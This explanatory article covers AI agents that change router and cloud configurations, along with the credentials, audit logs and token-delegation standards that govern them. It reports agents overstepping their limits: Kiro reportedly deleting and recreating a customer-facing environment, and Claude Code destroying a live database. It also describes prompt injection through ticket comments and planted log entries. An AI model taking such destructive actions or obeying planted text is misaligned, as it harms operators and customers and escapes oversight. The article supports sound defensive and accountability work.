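# AI agents that administer networks: delegated credentials, audit logs and accountability

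## How networks are administered, and what an AI agent changes

An AI network agent is a program built on a large language model that logs in to routers, firewalls or cloud networks and changes their settings on behalf of a person. Until recently, trained administrators did this work themselves or with scripts they wrote. A company that gives the work to an agent has to decide what the agent may access and change, what records of its work to keep, and who is accountable when a change goes wrong. It has to do this with tools designed for people typing at a terminal.

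A router passes packets of data from one network to another. Its configuration, which can run to thousands of lines, determines which routes it uses and which traffic it lets through. The access list is the part of the configuration that filters traffic, using an ordered set of rules that each permit or deny certain packets. The router checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. On most equipment, it drops a packet that matches no rule, even though the list contains no line for this.

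In an invented example, a network engineer named Alice has a change ticket, CHG-4127. A change ticket is the form a company uses to describe and approve a planned change. A partner firm's machines use the address range 203.0.113.0/24, meaning the 256 addresses that begin with 203.0.113, and they need to reach one server, at 198.51.100.20. Their traffic comes in through two routers, edge-1 and edge-2, and the job is to add one line to each router's access list.

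### Three ways to make the change

Alice can open a session to edge-1 over SSH, an encrypted form of remote login, and enter commands one at a time. This is the oldest method still in daily use, and its drawback is that every manufacturer has its own command language. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) gives the example of keeping a traffic path on links marked "red" and off links marked "blue". On Juniper equipment the administrator names the colours and writes "include" and "exclude", while on Cisco equipment the same goal takes a pair of hexadecimal numbers that stand for bits and a mask. The logic also differs. When there are several colours to include, Juniper's form accepts a link that has any of them, while Cisco's is stricter and combines the conditions with a logical AND.

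She can also send the change as structured data. NETCONF (Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues, 2011, *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)*) carries configuration in XML messages over SSH or another secure channel. A companion language, YANG, defines which settings exist and what values they can take, so software can check a message before the router acts on it. Many devices keep a "candidate" configuration beside the "running" one. The administrator can edit the candidate without affecting traffic, then issue a commit to make it live.

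Each edit in NETCONF has an operation. "Merge", the default, adds the new data to what is already there, while "replace" puts the new data in its place. For CHG-4127, this choice can determine whether the change is routine or causes an outage. Merging a single rule into the access list adds one line, but replacing the list with that rule deletes every other rule. A setting with no operation of its own takes that of its parent, so a "replace" high up in a message can also apply to the settings inside it. The 2011 text left out this inheritance rule, and a verified correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2014) adds it.

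The third way to change a network is through a controller, a central program that holds the intended state of many devices and pushes configuration to them. A cloud provider offers much the same thing as an API, a set of web requests that a customer's software can use to open a port or redirect a route. Alice would change one policy, and the controller would update edge-1 and edge-2 for her. This keeps her from accidentally making the two routers differ, but one bad request can reach every device under the controller.

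### One command, from login to log

A company with hundreds of routers runs a central server for authentication, authorization and accounting (AAA) so that it doesn't have to keep a separate list of users on each router. The server checks who is acting, determines what they may do, and records what they did. For network equipment, the usual protocol between router and server is TACACS+, which Cisco introduced in 1993. *The Terminal Access Controller Access-Control System Plus (TACACS+) Protocol* (Dahm, Ota and colleagues, 2020) documents it. Here is what happens when Alice adds her line to edge-1 by hand.

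1. **Login.** Alice connects over SSH. In the simplest form of password login, edge-1 sends the server her username, the line she came in on and the address she connected from. The server replies with a request for her password, edge-1 passes the password on, and the server answers pass or fail.
2. **Authorization.** She types `permit ip 203.0.113.0 0.0.0.255 host 198.51.100.20`. Before running it, edge-1 sends the server a request with the service ("shell"), the command ("permit") and each argument in order. The server checks these against its policy. It can approve the request, refuse it, or approve it with different arguments from those Alice typed.
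3. **Execution.** On approval, edge-1 runs the command, and the rule takes effect.
4. **Accounting.** Edge-1 sends a record of the command to the server, which may reply "success" only once it has stored the record.

Many sites use a simpler variant of step 2. The server assigns a privilege level between 0 and 15 when the session opens, and the router then allows any command permitted at that level without sending the server another request. Where a site needs a log of commands, Dahm and colleagues require the router to send an accounting record for every command, however it was authorized.

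The record itself is short:

| Field | What it holds | Alice's command |
|---|---|---|
| flags | Whether this marks a start, a stop or an interim update | start |
| user | The account name | alice |
| port | The line on the router that carries the session | tty2 |
| rem_addr | The address the user connected from | 192.0.2.15 |
| authen_method, authen_type, authen_service | How the user logged in | TACACS+, plain password, login |
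| priv_lvl | The privilege level, 0 to 15 | 15 |
| task_id | A label that ties a start record to its stop record | 8812 |
| start_time, stop_time, elapsed_time, timezone | When the action ran, in seconds since the start of 1970 | start_time 1796115600 |
| service, cmd, cmd-arg | The command and its arguments | shell, permit, and the rest of the line |
| err_msg | A text on the status of the action | none |

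For a human administrator, this is a decent record of events. But it has no standard field for the ticket or for a second party on whose behalf the account holder acts. Its "reason" field is for system events such as a clock change. A site can add its own fields, since the protocol allows extra arguments, but both the router and the server have to support them. The three parts of AAA are also separate. Dahm and colleagues note that nothing in the protocol ties an authorization request to the login that came before it, so an auditor has to match the two by username, line and time.

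The older form of the protocol hides the contents of its messages with a scheme based on MD5, an outdated hash function, and doesn't protect them against alteration. Someone positioned between router and server could rewrite accounting records in transit, so according to the protocol's specification, such logs are unfit for auditing unless the network around them is secure. *Terminal Access Controller Access-Control System Plus (TACACS+) over TLS 1.3* (Dahm, Heasley and colleagues, 2025) replaces the old scheme with the modern encryption that protects web traffic, and requires router and server to prove their identities to each other. It was published only in December 2025, and part of it covers migration, so logs from older connections are likely to be around for some time.

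### Why a small change can do great harm

A mistake on a router, unlike most software mistakes, damages whatever depends on the device, and that often includes the means of repair. Suppose the access list on edge-1 also filters traffic from the company's management network, and one of its existing lines permits SSH from there. If Alice means to add a rule to the list but replaces the list instead, the one remaining rule lets the partner reach the server, and edge-1 drops everything else, including traffic from Alice's own SSH session. If the AAA server is on the same management network, edge-1 can no longer complete an exchange with it, and the central log may stop at the command that caused the trouble.

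Something similar happened across Canada on 8 July 2022, when staff at the telecom company Rogers deleted an access-list filter from a set of routers while tidying up configuration files. The filter held back routing information, rather than users' packets as Alice's list does. Without it, a flood of routes reached the network's core routers, which crashed within minutes. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), more than 12 million customers lost service, emergency calls and electronic payments failed, and the outage lasted about 26 hours.

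Rogers staff spent much of that time getting to the fault. The management network ran over the same core that had failed, so remote staff could not log in, and the company had to send people to the routers. Many of them could not phone each other, because their phones were on Rogers too. They had no access to the error logs at first, and took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had also made several changes in the same overnight window, so staff were unsure which one to undo. The deleted filter triggered the outage, but its scale owed a good deal to the state of the rest of the network. Xona Partners found that the routers also had no limit on how many routes they would accept, which could have prevented the collapse.

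New equipment can have the same effect as a deleted line. In November 2026 a fault in the US Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped air traffic nationwide. *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026) quotes the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, as tracing the fault to a switchover of routers at one site in Arkansas, which flooded the network and disrupted much older equipment elsewhere. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, later attributed it to an incompatibility between routers, as reported in *Two routers that couldn't work together disrupted 18,000 US flights* (TechSpot, 2026). Neither explanation involves an AI agent, and no agent was involved in the Rogers outage. People cause failures like these without agents, so any judgement of agents has to start from that baseline.

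The confirmed commit has long given network engineers a good defence against locking themselves out. It is a change that the device undoes unless someone confirms it within a set time, by default 600 seconds. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* recommends it for changes that might block management access. If Alice's replacement list cuts her off, she cannot send the confirmation, and after ten minutes edge-1 restores the old list. It may do so sooner, because Enns and colleagues require the device to restore the old configuration as soon as the session that made the change ends, unless the administrator has marked the commit to "persist" beyond it.

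This defence catches only mistakes that prevent the confirmation or that somebody notices within the ten minutes. If the new list had kept Alice's SSH line but dropped the rules for forty customers, she could still have confirmed it. The feature works only on devices with a candidate configuration. Where several people share that configuration, the automatic undo can remove a colleague's change along with the faulty one, unless the first user has locked the configuration.

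### What makes an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software called a harness runs it in a loop that lets it call tools, read the results and choose the next step. Suppose Alice, instead of typing commands, asks an agent called netops-agent to carry out CHG-4127. The harness sends the model her request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a short piece of structured text that names a tool, perhaps one that fetches a configuration, and its argument, edge-1. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool, appends the router's response to the text so far and calls the model again. This time the output might name a tool that edits configuration and include the XML to send. The loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call.

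The model never connects to the router directly. Every command passes through the harness, which can run it, block it, hold it until Alice approves, or record it in its own log. The harness or the tool, not the model, also holds the credential, meaning the password, key or token that edge-1 accepts as proof of the right to act. The router treats the session like any other. If the tool logs in as Alice, the accounting record has "alice" in the user field and the address of the machine running the tool. Nothing in the record shows whether Alice typed a command or a model composed it.

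Harnesses increasingly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. A network team or a manufacturer runs an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The harness fetches the list and adds it to the model's input. When the model's output calls a tool, the harness sends the call to the server, which carries it out on the network and returns the result as text. Any harness that supports MCP can use any MCP server without custom code.

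MCP standardises the form of a tool call, but whoever writes the server decides what each tool can do. One server might offer a tool that can only add a single permit rule to a named list. Another might offer a tool that runs any command on any router. Both tools are called in the same way, but the second lets the model do anything the server's credential allows.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype that shows how the parts can fit together. A central model takes a request in everyday language and looks up the current state of the network in a store that the system refreshes with each query. A separate model then writes the configuration in YANG form, and in the full design conventional software, rather than a model, translates this into each manufacturer's language. A checking program returns any errors to the agent, which can try again, and the user reviews the final result. The store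 is needed because a network has far more settings than anyone would write out in a request. By their estimate, a simple switch has over 150, and a modest network of eight switches has over 1,000. The test scores are of little use now because they come from GPT-4o, which later models have long overtaken. The design has dated less, but it has a weakness, because the last check falls to the users and the prototype is meant for people without network training.

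Commercial practice looks cautious, at least in published descriptions. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research systems and industry prototypes and describes a common pattern. The model interprets the request, gathers evidence and drafts the change, while controllers, checking programs and change-management systems still control what reaches the network. However, the survey defines this generation of systems partly by the fact that execution stays outside the model. A product that let a model commit its own changes would fit that category badly, so its absence from the pattern does not show that nobody runs one.

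### Why an agent is not a script

Administrators have automated their work for decades, and a script can also replace an access list by mistake. But Alice can read a script before she runs it, a colleague can test it in a lab, and it will do the same thing each time it gets the same inputs. An agent's steps do not exist until it runs, because the model composes each one from the request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps. A second run of the same task may take a different path.

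This is also why anyone would want an agent. If edge-2 uses a different name for its access list, a script written for edge-1 fails or, worse, creates a new list that filters nothing. An agent can read the configuration of edge-2, find the right list and adjust. The same freedom makes the failure in CHG-4127 possible. Netops-agent reads the access list on edge-1, drafts an edit that contains only the new rule, and marks it "replace". The XML is well formed and the account has permission to edit access lists, so the edit passes every check that looks only at syntax or permission, and edge-1 loses its connection to the management network.

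An agent can also mistake text it reads for instructions, a problem with no real counterpart in scripts. During a task, an agent reads a lot of text, including tickets, configuration comments, log entries and the descriptions that engineers attach to interfaces. The model receives all of it in the same stream as Alice's request. If someone has written in a ticket comment that the partner also needs SSH access to every router, the model may take the sentence as part of its task and act on it, whereas a script could only copy the comment into a file. Text that an agent mistakes for an instruction in this way is called prompt injection.

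Logs deserve particular suspicion because outsiders can often write to them, even if only by trying to log in with a strange username. Before such agents existed, Dahm and colleagues warned that an attacker might plant accounting entries "designed to make systems behave in unintended ways". They meant the servers and other programs that process the log. An agent that reads the log to find out why edge-1 is unreachable is one of those programs, and it may also hold a credential for the router.

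### Authority, record and responsibility

CHG-4127 raises three questions for Alice's employer. What authority should netops-agent have had on edge-1, and under whose name? What record must its actions leave so that someone who was not there can tell who did what, with what permission and to what effect? Who is accountable for the outage: Alice, who asked for the change; the team that set up the agent; or the company that built it?

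Engineers and vendors give four broad answers to the question of authority, and each brings its own answers to the other two.

- **The operator's own login.** The agent is a tool in Alice's hands, like her terminal, so it works under her account and she answers for what it does.
- **A separate identity.** Netops-agent has an account of its own and acts on a short-lived token that names both the agent and Alice, so that the log shows the two of them.
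- **Proposal without commit.** The agent drafts the change but cannot make it take effect, which only a separate system can do after its own checks.
- **Action without approval of each command.** The agent carries out the whole task by itself, and safety rests on limits set beforehand, on monitoring and on the ability to undo a change quickly.

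## The agent as the operator's tool, using the operator's own login

The simplest way to give netops-agent access to edge-1 is to let it use Alice's login. The harness runs on her laptop, opens an SSH session with her username and key, and sends the commands the model writes. The router treats every command as Alice's. People who favour this arrangement think this is accurate as well as convenient, because the agent is a tool she chose to use, and whoever uses a tool is responsible for the result.

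### The case for one login

Network engineers have long run scripts under their own accounts. Many use Ansible, an open-source program that applies the same change to many machines. Juniper Networks' *Use Ansible to Configure Junos Devices* requires the user account making a change to have permission to alter the relevant parts of each device's configuration. In an example from Juniper Networks' *Connect to Junos Devices Using Ansible*, the script reads the user's credentials from a vault file. If such a script deletes the wrong line, the engineer who ran it has to explain the mistake. Defenders of the tool view see no reason why adding a language model to the program should change this.

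They also point out that the company has already assigned Alice a role that defines what she may do, logs her actions, and will close her account when she leaves. An agent that uses her login is subject to these controls from the first day and gains no permission she lacks. A second set of permissions for agents would need its own reviews and could become inconsistent with the first.

In March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reported that its customers also wanted agents to work with their existing permissions, without a separate model for AI. AWS runs MCP servers that let agents call more than 15,000 of its APIs, and it was dropping the special permissions that had governed this access. A call from an agent now needs the same permissions as a direct call from the user. Some customers had used the old permissions to keep agents out, and AWS warns them that rules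 based on those permissions no longer block anything.

The last argument is that a single login leaves one person to answer for what was done, and she can't blame the software. Makers of agents also hold the user responsible. In August 2026 Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that the agent "only has the permissions you grant it" and that they were responsible for reviewing the commands it proposed.

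Alexey Grigorev, a software engineer, took roughly this view when he accepted the blame for damage done by Claude Code. He was using it to update a website when it began to destroy the live system, including a database with years of course data. According to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks that should have stopped it. The tool view fits his case unusually well because the same person ran the agent, decided how closely to check it and stood to lose the data, which is often not so in a company with hundreds of routers.

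### The Kiro case

A disruption at AWS in December 2025 publicly tested the view that an agent is the operator's tool. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI in a published rebuttal.

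The two accounts agree on a good deal. Both describe a December disruption to a single service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, since it called the tool's involvement a "coincidence". It also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It says it later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, which requires a colleague's check before anyone works on live systems.

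In its statement, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment, and it called the interruption "brief" without giving a length. It described the effect as very small, saying that one region was affected, other services kept running, and no customer contacted it about the interruption. Employees also told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that was normally required. Amazon's decision to make peer review mandatory is consistent with that account but doesn't prove it.

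A second event and the cause are still in dispute. The newspaper reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon's answers are hard to reconcile. It told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its own statement, Amazon then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both answers could be true if the earlier incident hit something outside AWS, but Amazon does not offer that explanation in the statement.

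Amazon has a point about the cause. If the engineer's role had not allowed the deletion, Kiro's decision would have produced an error message instead of an outage. Amazon is also right that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". But the role's permissions explain only why the deletion was possible, not why the agent chose to delete a working environment. An engineer with the same role might well have thought that a strange way to make a change. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statement gives no figures.

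AWS's own guidance from April 2026 weakens the comparison with other tools. AWS explains that developers hold broad permissions because they use judgement about what to delete and when. An agent that inherits those permissions works without that judgement, and it can make thousands of calls in seconds. By this reasoning, a role that is reasonable for an engineer can be misconfigured for her agent.

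The phrase "user error" may also cover both the engineer who ran Kiro and a second person who set up the role. Amazon does not say who misconfigured the role. If its permissions were broader than the engineer expected, blaming that engineer for the outage is at least partly wrong.

A similar argument followed in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes an internal briefing note that listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". Nolan reports Amazon's reply that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was again user error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far. Yet the new sign-off rule was specifically for AI-assisted changes, which is hard to reconcile with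 the position that the choice of tool makes no difference.

### What edge-1 records

Suppose netops-agent adds the line for CHG-4127 correctly, from Alice's laptop and through her login, by typing the command into an SSH session as she would. Edge-1 sends the AAA server a record with this content:

```
user=alice   port=tty2   rem_addr=192.0.2.15   priv_lvl=15
task_id=8812   start_time=1796115600   service=shell
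cmd=permit   cmd-arg=ip   cmd-arg=203.0.113.0   cmd-arg=0.0.0.255
cmd-arg=host   cmd-arg=198.51.100.20
```

If Alice had typed the line herself at the same moment, edge-1 would have sent exactly the same record.

An investigator could look for indirect signs. If the agent ran on a server instead of the laptop, the recorded address would be different, which helps as long as Alice never works from that server. Some equipment doesn't record a useful address. In the border controller record that Oracle's *Accounting Scenario* goes through field by field, the field for the user's address contains "localhost", the address a machine uses for itself. Commands that arrive a fraction of a second apart suggest a program, but Alice might have pasted them in.

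The log also has no obvious place for an agent label. The task_id is not a reliable place for one, because the TACACS+ specification from the IETF, the internet standards body, forbids servers to assume anything about its format. The company could add an "agent" field of its own, but edge-1 could fill it in only if it received a signal that an agent was present, and an ordinary SSH login as Alice carries no such signal.

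None of this matters much while changes go well. But suppose the agent replaces the access list, edge-1 loses its connection to the management network, and the last entries in the log are under Alice's name. The company can't tell from the router's log whether Alice replaced the list by hand, the model did it on its own, or the model was following a sentence planted in the ticket. The company would want to respond differently to each, by training Alice, changing the agent's tools or finding out who wrote the ticket.

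The harness may have kept a log that settles the question. But if that log is an ordinary file on Alice's laptop, both Alice and an agent running under her account can probably edit it. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that, without further isolation, a shell command they approve "can still write anywhere your user account can".

### Impersonation and shared credentials

In the 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who work on digital identity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), class an agent's use of its operator's login as credential sharing, which security staff have warned against for as long as there have been passwords. A login is supposed to tie each action to one party, and it can't do that when two parties use it, even if both are trustworthy.

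The post calls this impersonation. The agent acts under Alice's identity, so the record shows only her, whether or not anyone means to deceive. This undermines non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny having taken or authorized an action. If Alice says after the outage that she never asked for the list to be replaced, no one can tell from the log whether that is true.

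A separate complaint is that the agent can reach more than it needs. CHG-4127 needs one line on each of two routers, but an agent in Alice's account can use everything her account can, including routers unrelated to the ticket. Fisher and Galluzzo expect agents to use such access more than people do, because an agent given a broad goal may try several ways to achieve it. One of these may involve a forgotten credential that gives the agent still more power.

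A login shared with an agent also tends to become available to other programs. Ganjian (2025), in *Network Automation with AI and Junos MCP Server*, sets up an agent in a Juniper lab with a file that lists three routers, the username "jnpr" and its password in plain text. Ganjian asks for a new address on one router, and the model calls a tool that writes the configuration and commits it. Ganjian checks the result by logging in to the router, also as "jnpr". The router's comparison of the old and new configurations shows the added lines but not whether Ganjian or the agent added them. When the MCP server started, it logged a warning that it was "open to all clients" because nobody had created access tokens. Any program that could reach the server could therefore have used the same login.

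This was a demonstration, and the software supports both client tokens and SSH keys. But NIST notes that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get a proof of concept running, and they can easily stay in use after the demonstration ends. An agent can even collect a password during a task through elicitation, an MCP feature that allows requests for more input from the user. MCP's guidance is not to use elicitation for sensitive information, but the mechanism doesn't prevent it.

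Defenders of the tool view can fairly reject the word "impersonation", since nobody accuses a script of impersonating the engineer who runs it. But Alice can read a script before she runs it, so a record that she ran it is nearly as good as a record that she chose each command. With an agent, Alice decides to hand over the job and the model decides to replace the list, yet both decisions are logged under her name. A company can make a rule that Alice is responsible for whatever happens under her login, though a court might see it differently. The rule settles whom to ask, but it doesn't help anyone find out what happened.

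### Marking the session and narrowing the role

A better reply is to keep the shared login but mark the agent's use of it. AWS has built this into the MCP servers it runs. Each server adds a condition called `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, set to true, to the requests it receives and passes them on under the user's own credentials. The company can then write a rule that lets both Alice and her agent read stored files but blocks any deletion request marked this way. AWS's sample log entry shows the developer's role and session name as usual, plus an extra field naming the MCP server.

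This addresses much of NIST's complaint about identity without giving the agent an account. Because AWS adds the mark itself, neither the user nor the agent can forge it. The customer has to switch on the type of logging that captures calls made through AWS's servers. On an MCP server that the customer runs, the server's code has to attach the equivalent tags, so the log is only as reliable as that code.

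The bigger gap is that the mark depends on the route a request takes, not on whether an agent sent it. Coding agents can usually run shell commands. If the model deletes a file with AWS's ordinary command-line program, the request goes straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and no mark, so the rule against deletion by agents does not apply. AWS acknowledges this and tells customers to rely on the role's own limits for that route.

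When the agent and Alice share a login, however, any limit on the role also limits Alice. AWS acknowledges this problem with permission boundaries, which are caps that a security team can place on a role, and advises creating separate, narrower roles for agents. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a similar approach by the team that runs Kiro's servers. The team's agent investigates alarms through read-only accounts and leaves the decision to an engineer. One night it had a diagnosis ready in under 14 minutes. This is good evidence for narrow roles in diagnostic work, where 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, but weaker evidence for a job like CHG-4127, which requires changing a router.

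The remaining option is to hold the user responsible, which works only if she can check what the agent does. By November 2026, Claude Code in a terminal started by default in a mode where, as Anthropic describes it, a separate model reviews actions "instead of you". Users can switch to a manual mode or add their own rules, but someone who accepts the default may never see the command that causes a problem. After the Cost Explorer disruption, Amazon relied on peer review as well as individual responsibility. Peer review brings in a second person and covers commands typed by engineers as well as those run by an agent. This supports the tool view, because a control that was too weak for the agent was probably too weak for the engineers too.

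Edge-1 has no equivalent of the AWS mark. The closest the company could get with standard TACACS+ is a second username, such as alice-netops, that the server allows to run fewer commands. The accounting record would then distinguish Alice's commands from the agent's, but the agent would have its own identity instead of using her login. It would still have a long-lived password or key rather than a delegated token that expires.

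## The agent with its own identity and a delegated, short-lived token

The password for an account such as alice-netops would give access to every router the account can reach, at any hour, until somebody changed it. NIST and the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains widely used login standards, argue that the agent should instead have its own identity, tied to a responsible person. They also argue that it should get new authority for each task, and that this authority should expire soon after the task ends.

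### The case for a separate identity

NIST holds that an agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all bound to the person or system that operates it. Many agents run only for one job, and NIST thinks their credentials should be just as short-lived. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, emphasizes delegation, in which a user grants the agent limited authority and the agent's token identifies both the user and the agent.

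Besides making the log clearer, a separate identity lets the company cut off a misbehaving netops-agent without locking Alice out during an outage she has to repair. The company can also give the agent fewer permissions than Alice has.

South expects many companies to begin with a weaker version, the "enhanced service account". This is the kind of account companies already give to software, with added details such as the model's name, provider and version. It identifies the program that acted but not the person it acted for, so a company would know that netops-agent had changed edge-1 but would still have to find out who had asked for the change.

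The general idea has wide industry support. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and the network equipment maker Ericsson among the organisations that backed unique agent credentials, narrow permissions and fast revocation. Some of them sell products with these features, so their support is better evidence of where the market is going than of how well the design works.

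### From Alice's login to a token for CHG-4127

The design is based on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the web pages that ask whether an app may read your calendar. A program called an authorization server gives the app a token, a piece of data that allows limited access for a limited time, and the app never gets your password. The server signs the token with a secret key, so any service that has the matching public key can detect whether the token was forged or altered.

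Ordinary OAuth gives a token to one program for one user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how to exchange existing tokens for a new one that identifies both the user and whoever is acting for her. For CHG-4127, the exchange could work as follows.

1. **Alice logs in.** The authorization server checks her identity and issues a token in her name. It can add a field called `may_act`, which states that netops-agent may act for her.
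2. **The agent identifies itself.** The harness obtains a second token, which identifies netops-agent.
3. **The harness requests an exchange.** It sends the server Alice's token as the `subject_token` and the agent's as the `actor_token`, with a label for the type of each. It also gives the service where it will use the new token (the `audience`) and the permissions it wants (the `scope`).
4. **The server decides.** It validates both tokens and checks its policy, perhaps with the help of `may_act`, to see whether this agent may act for Alice in this way. It can refuse, or grant less than the harness asked for.
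5. **The server replies.** The reply contains the new token, its type and usually its lifetime in seconds. If the permissions differ from those in the request, the reply has to list them.
6. **The harness uses the token.** It attaches the token to each request, and the receiving service checks the signature, audience, expiry and permissions before it acts.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

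```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "netops-agent" },
  "aud": "https://broker.example.com",
  "iat": 1796115300,
  "exp": 1796117100,
  "scope": "acl.add"
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss | The issuer, which is the company's authorization server |
| sub | The subject, Alice, on whose behalf the agent acts |
| act | The actor, netops-agent, which uses the authority |
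| aud | The audience, meaning the only service that should accept the token. Here it is a broker, which logs in to the routers for the agent because they cannot read tokens |
| iat | The time of issue, 08:55 UTC on 1 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| exp | The expiry time, 30 minutes later |
| scope | The permitted action, in the company's own vocabulary: adding entries to access lists |

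The scheme depends on the `act` field, but the field is optional. If the harness sends Alice's token without an actor token, the exchange can produce only an impersonation token, which identifies Alice alone. Even if the harness sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token identifies the agent. A company that adopts token exchange can therefore still have logs that show only Alice.

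Jones and colleagues also let each company decide whether the server checks who is requesting the exchange. If it doesn't, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

An agent may also pass part of its job to a second agent. The new token then has nested `act` fields, with the current actor in the outermost field and earlier actors inside it. Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to base its decision on the subject and the current actor alone. The earlier actors are recorded only as history, so a broker that does not trust netops-agent may not refuse a request merely because netops-agent appears earlier in the chain.

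The token also does not prove that Alice wanted this change. The `may_act` field shows that the agent may act for her, and the exchange shows that the harness had a valid token belonging to her. If a sentence planted in a ticket leads the model to request a token for a different job, that token will still have "alice" in its subject field.

### What the additions repair

**Rich Authorization Requests** deal with the vagueness of scopes. The scope "acl.add" covers any entry in any list on any router that the broker serves. Scopes and targets also combine bluntly, because a token with two scopes and two audiences allows both actions at both services. This extension, RAR for short, replaces the single word with a structured description:

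```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "acl_entry",
  "actions": ["add"],
  "devices": ["edge-1", "edge-2"],
  "rule": "permit ip 203.0.113.0/24 host 198.51.100.20",
  "ticket": "CHG-4127"
}]
```

The broker uses the `type` field to interpret the other fields, which specify the permitted action, the two routers, the exact rule and the change ticket. RAR provides only the general format, so the company has to define an "acl_entry" itself and write the code that compares each proposed edit with it. It must do the same for routes, interfaces and everything else an agent might change.

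**Sender-constrained tokens** protect against the use of stolen tokens. The token in the example is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, and NIST notes that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the harness creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For every request, the harness must then sign a fresh proof that covers the address it is calling and the time. A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce that proof. DPoP doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes, because the harness signs bad requests too.

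**Transaction Tokens** protect a request as it passes through a company's own systems. The broker might consist of one program that receives the request, another that works out the edit and a third that logs in to the router. If they pass along only Alice's name, a compromised program in the middle could change the address range or invent a request. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that the first program exchange the incoming token for an internal one containing the subject, the purpose, a unique transaction number and details that must not change, such as the rule itself. Each program checks the token's signature and can compare the details with what it has been asked to do.

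In the July 2026 Transaction Tokens draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues, the issuing service sets a scope as narrow as it can, and every program must then pass the token on unmodified. The third program therefore has the same authority as the first, although NIST describes Transaction Tokens as a way to narrow authority as it passes from one party to the next. Tulshibagwale and colleagues want token lifetimes of minutes or less because an attacker can replay a captured token. A program can also refuse any transaction number it has seen before, but this is hard where several copies of the program run without shared memory.

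South points to two other ways to narrow authority at each delegation. The agent can request a narrower token from the authorization server each time, which keeps control in one place but adds delay. Or it can use token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which let a holder add restrictions without contacting the server, though South warns that these tokens are difficult to revoke.

**SPIFFE and WIMSE** supply the proof of identity in step 2. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives a running program a short-lived cryptographic identity that its software renews automatically. If netops-agent used a stored password instead, anyone who copied it could pose as the agent. SPIRE, the software that commonly implements SPIFFE, checks facts about the program and the machine it runs on before issuing the identity. WIMSE, an IETF effort on workload identity in multi-system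 environments, builds on this kind of identity and defines how programs prove their identities to each other with each connection or request.

A SPIFFE identity shows which software is running but not whether it is behaving well. The harness keeps the same valid identity after the model reads a malicious ticket comment. South would add the model and its version to the identity, so that a company could, for example, refuse write access to a model it has not tested. SPIFFE also depends on control of the machines involved, so it suits an agent on a company server better than one on a laptop or at another firm.

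**The Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules** prevent a token issued for one tool from being used to access another. *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the protocol's 28 July revision, requires a harness to state which server it wants a token for, and requires a server to reject tokens issued for any other recipient. A server that needs access to another system must get a separate token and must not pass on the one it received. An MCP server for network tools therefore can't forward the harness's token to the broker and must make its own exchange, which gives the authorization server another chance to refuse.

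These rules apply only where a company uses them. A draft of the Model Context Protocol from before the July revision made authorization optional and said that local servers, which run on the same machine as the harness, should take credentials from their environment instead. An agent on Alice's laptop could be set up this way, and its only credential may then be a stored password.

A newer proposal, *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), addresses the missing proof of Alice's consent. The broker could answer a request with a signed description of the exact change and a demand for approval. The agent relays the description, which it can't alter undetected, to the authorization server, which asks Alice or a change board. If they agree, the server issues a token for that change alone. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) points out that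 approval today often means the agent asks the user a question on screen, and the service that carries out the action can't verify the answer.

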